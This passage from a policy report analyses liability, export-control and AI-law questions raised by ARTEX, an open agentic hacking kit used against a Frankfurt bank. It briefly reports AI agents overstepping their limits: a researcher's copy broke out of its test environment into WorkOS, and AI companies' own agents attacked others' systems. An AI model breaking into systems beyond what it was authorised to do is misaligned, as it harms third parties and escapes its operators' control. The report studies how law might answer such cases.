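### When nobody intended the break-in

Intent is a poor test when an agent does something its operator didn't want. If the attacker's agent goes on from the bank to one of the bank's software suppliers, a court could fairly hold him responsible. The case of the researcher whose copy of ARTEX broke into WorkOS is harder, because he meant to stay inside a test environment.

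*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate among American lawmakers and lawyers over whether AI companies can be held liable for such hacks under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would settle part of that debate. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, people who knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack.

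The bill could change the Munich developer's position if American law applied to him. Anyone who writes a penetration-testing kit knows it can be used to hack, so an honest purpose would no longer be enough, and he would have to show that his safeguards were reasonable. A court would have to decide whether a safeguard that any user can delete is reasonable, and whether someone who wrote a harness without a model has developed an agent. If the court ruled against him, American authors would be safest not publishing.

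The senators introduced the bill in October 2026. Their statements were about large AI companies whose own agents had attacked others, not ARTEX. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, they will have to introduce it again.

### Export control

Export controls apply whether or not anyone meant to commit a crime. A government lists sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge, and exporters need a licence to send them abroad. The relevant list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their controls. In 2013, after companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the states added entries on "intrusion software". The arrangement has no legal force of its own. The EU applies the entries through its Dual-Use Regulation, and the United States has applied them since March 2022 through the Commerce Department's export rules.

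To count as intrusion software, software must be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". It must also extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program carries out outside instructions. The entries control systems and software "specially designed or modified" to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

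Much of what the Munich kit does falls outside this definition. A scanner extracts no protected data and doesn't hide. Guessing a password doesn't defeat the countermeasures in the definition, which are techniques for running code safely, such as isolating a program from the rest of the machine. If the agents got into the bank with a weak password and copied what they found, they may not have used intrusion software at all. A part of the kit that writes exploits to get around those techniques and delivers them to the target would fit the definition much better, but it's debatable whether that makes the whole kit "specially designed" for the purpose.

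The debate doesn't matter for the free version. The Wassenaar lists exempt software in the public domain, which they define as software available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". An open-source licence meets that condition even though the author keeps the copyright. The EU has the same exemption, and the American rules also leave out published software. The developer in Munich and the forker in Leeds can therefore put the kit online without an export licence.

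A developer who follows advice to be more careful may face stricter export controls. Suppose he closes the source and sells a professional edition, with an exploit generator, only to customers he has checked. The exemption for public-domain software no longer applies, so he may need a licence to sell that edition to a bank in Nairobi, although he needed none to let anyone, including criminals, download the earlier version. Export control is therefore weakest for the kits that spread most easily. There are still good reasons for the exemption, since licensing publication would burden researchers and, in the United States, raise free-speech objections.

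Since 2017, a separate exception has excluded vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents from the technology entries. Security researchers had objected that, under the original entries, they might need a licence to explain an exploit to a software maker in another country. The exception covers technical knowledge, but not the software that generates or delivers an attack.

The United States also allows many controlled exports without an individual licence, under an exception for cybersecurity items. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use the item "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator" of a system. The law thus takes account of the target's permission, which is missing from the tool call, but an exporter usually has only the customer's word that the target has agreed.

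China doesn't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so none of this governed the original release of ARTEX.

### AI law and a kit without a model

The EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Munich kit infers nothing until somebody connects a model. On a literal reading, the developer published a component and the attacker completed the system. Meyers compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the rest of the car, which helps illustrate the opposing argument. A car without an engine is still recognisably a car, and the developer designed every part of the kit to work with a model that anyone can connect.

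However, calling the kit an AI system would add few duties. The Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. Most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are safety components and other regulated products, along with systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Penetration testing isn't one of those areas, so even a seller who bundled a model with the kit would probably have few obligations. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

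The Act has more rules for the company that trained the model. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The criteria for identifying such a model include "the tools it has access to", and the Act's preamble lists "the effects of interaction and tool use" among the risks to consider. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse and that the voluntary Code of Practice requires much more. Neither requires providers to police kits that other people write.

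The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. A common estimate multiplies the model's active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, so

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

or about a third of the threshold. The Flash models that ARTEX users prefer are newer and may have taken more or less computing power than that. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it would have to decide to do so. The Act applies to providers that offer models in the EU wherever they are based, so a Chinese company isn't exempt for being Chinese.

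The attacker might also have removed the model's refusals by further training. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so it generally wouldn't make the attacker a provider.

The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois also target companies that develop very large models, not people who write software around them. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, thirty times the estimate for V3, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes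 effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports.

The theft from the Frankfurt bank wouldn't count as a catastrophe under California's law, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. An attacker who closely supervises his agents could do the same damage without meeting this requirement. The requirement makes sense for a law about losing control of AI, but not for one about criminals' tools.

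### What governments have done since October 2026

Governments responded first with warnings. *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse* (Fu, 2026) reports that cyber agencies in at least seven countries or blocs have issued them. The warnings describe what defenders should look for but don't make anything illegal. New legal measures have mostly concerned models, chips and trade with China, and few would apply to a tool kit.

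American officials have concentrated on Chinese models. The FBI found these to be the most common on attackers' ARTEX consoles, but Anthropic and Google have both caught attackers using the two companies' models. *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a partisan account from Freedom Bunker, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrongly said all AI attacks come from Chinese models.

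On 20 November two House committee chairmen published a report on Chinese open-weight models. It groups its recommendations under headings such as building an American alternative and knowing which models are running (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, there are 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations aren't law. The investigation behind them began in April, three months before ARTEX appeared. A ban would protect agencies from flaws in models they run themselves, but an outside attacker could still use DeepSeek to attack them.

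*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of 15 October, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for copying American models. The list restricts what Americans may export to a company, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading a model the company has already released. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities on 19 October over the alleged theft of Google's AI trade secrets. Those sanctions were unrelated to ARTEX.

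The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is an interim final rule, so it has legal force. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains that suppliers need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The certificate thief's two-week campaign cost at most $1,500 in model fees, which would rent about one and a half chips for the same period at $3 an hour each. The rule might slow the training of future Chinese models, but it wouldn't affect an attacker running existing ones.

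In the House, Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of powerful models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Kasanmascheff (2026) describes the 19 November version as a revised outline in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. It would set a federal minimum standard and generally leave in place state laws that are at least as protective.

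The White House accord with six technology companies remains voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls they promised are meant to keep their own models from getting into systems unexpectedly. The accord does not bind people who write independent kits.

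China has proposed the measure that comes closest to controlling tools. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the additions were open for comment for a month, but that exporters had to start registering immediately. The draft also covers solar panels and gene therapies, so the ministries had probably been preparing it since well before CrowdStrike's report on the Korean banks, which came out nine days before the draft.

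Accounts differ on which AI tools China's proposed export ban would cover. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, say it covers tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, instead lists agents that serve key infrastructure, defence and core government work. A commercial kit such as ARTEX Pro might be covered under the first description but probably not under the second.

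The free copies of ARTEX should fall outside the controls either way. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft leaves out open-source technology already in the public domain and promises easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. So China may have much the same gap as the Wassenaar states. The draft would require a licence for model weights above certain thresholds, including 2 trillion parameters for models trained on "important data" or a place among the world's top ten. The small, cheap models that ARTEX's users prefer could well fall below these thresholds.

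Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights. The draft may have caused this, though Alibaba also has a commercial reason to stop giving its best model away. If the changes last, new open-weight models will be less useful to attackers, but attackers can still use the DeepSeek and GLM models they have already downloaded.
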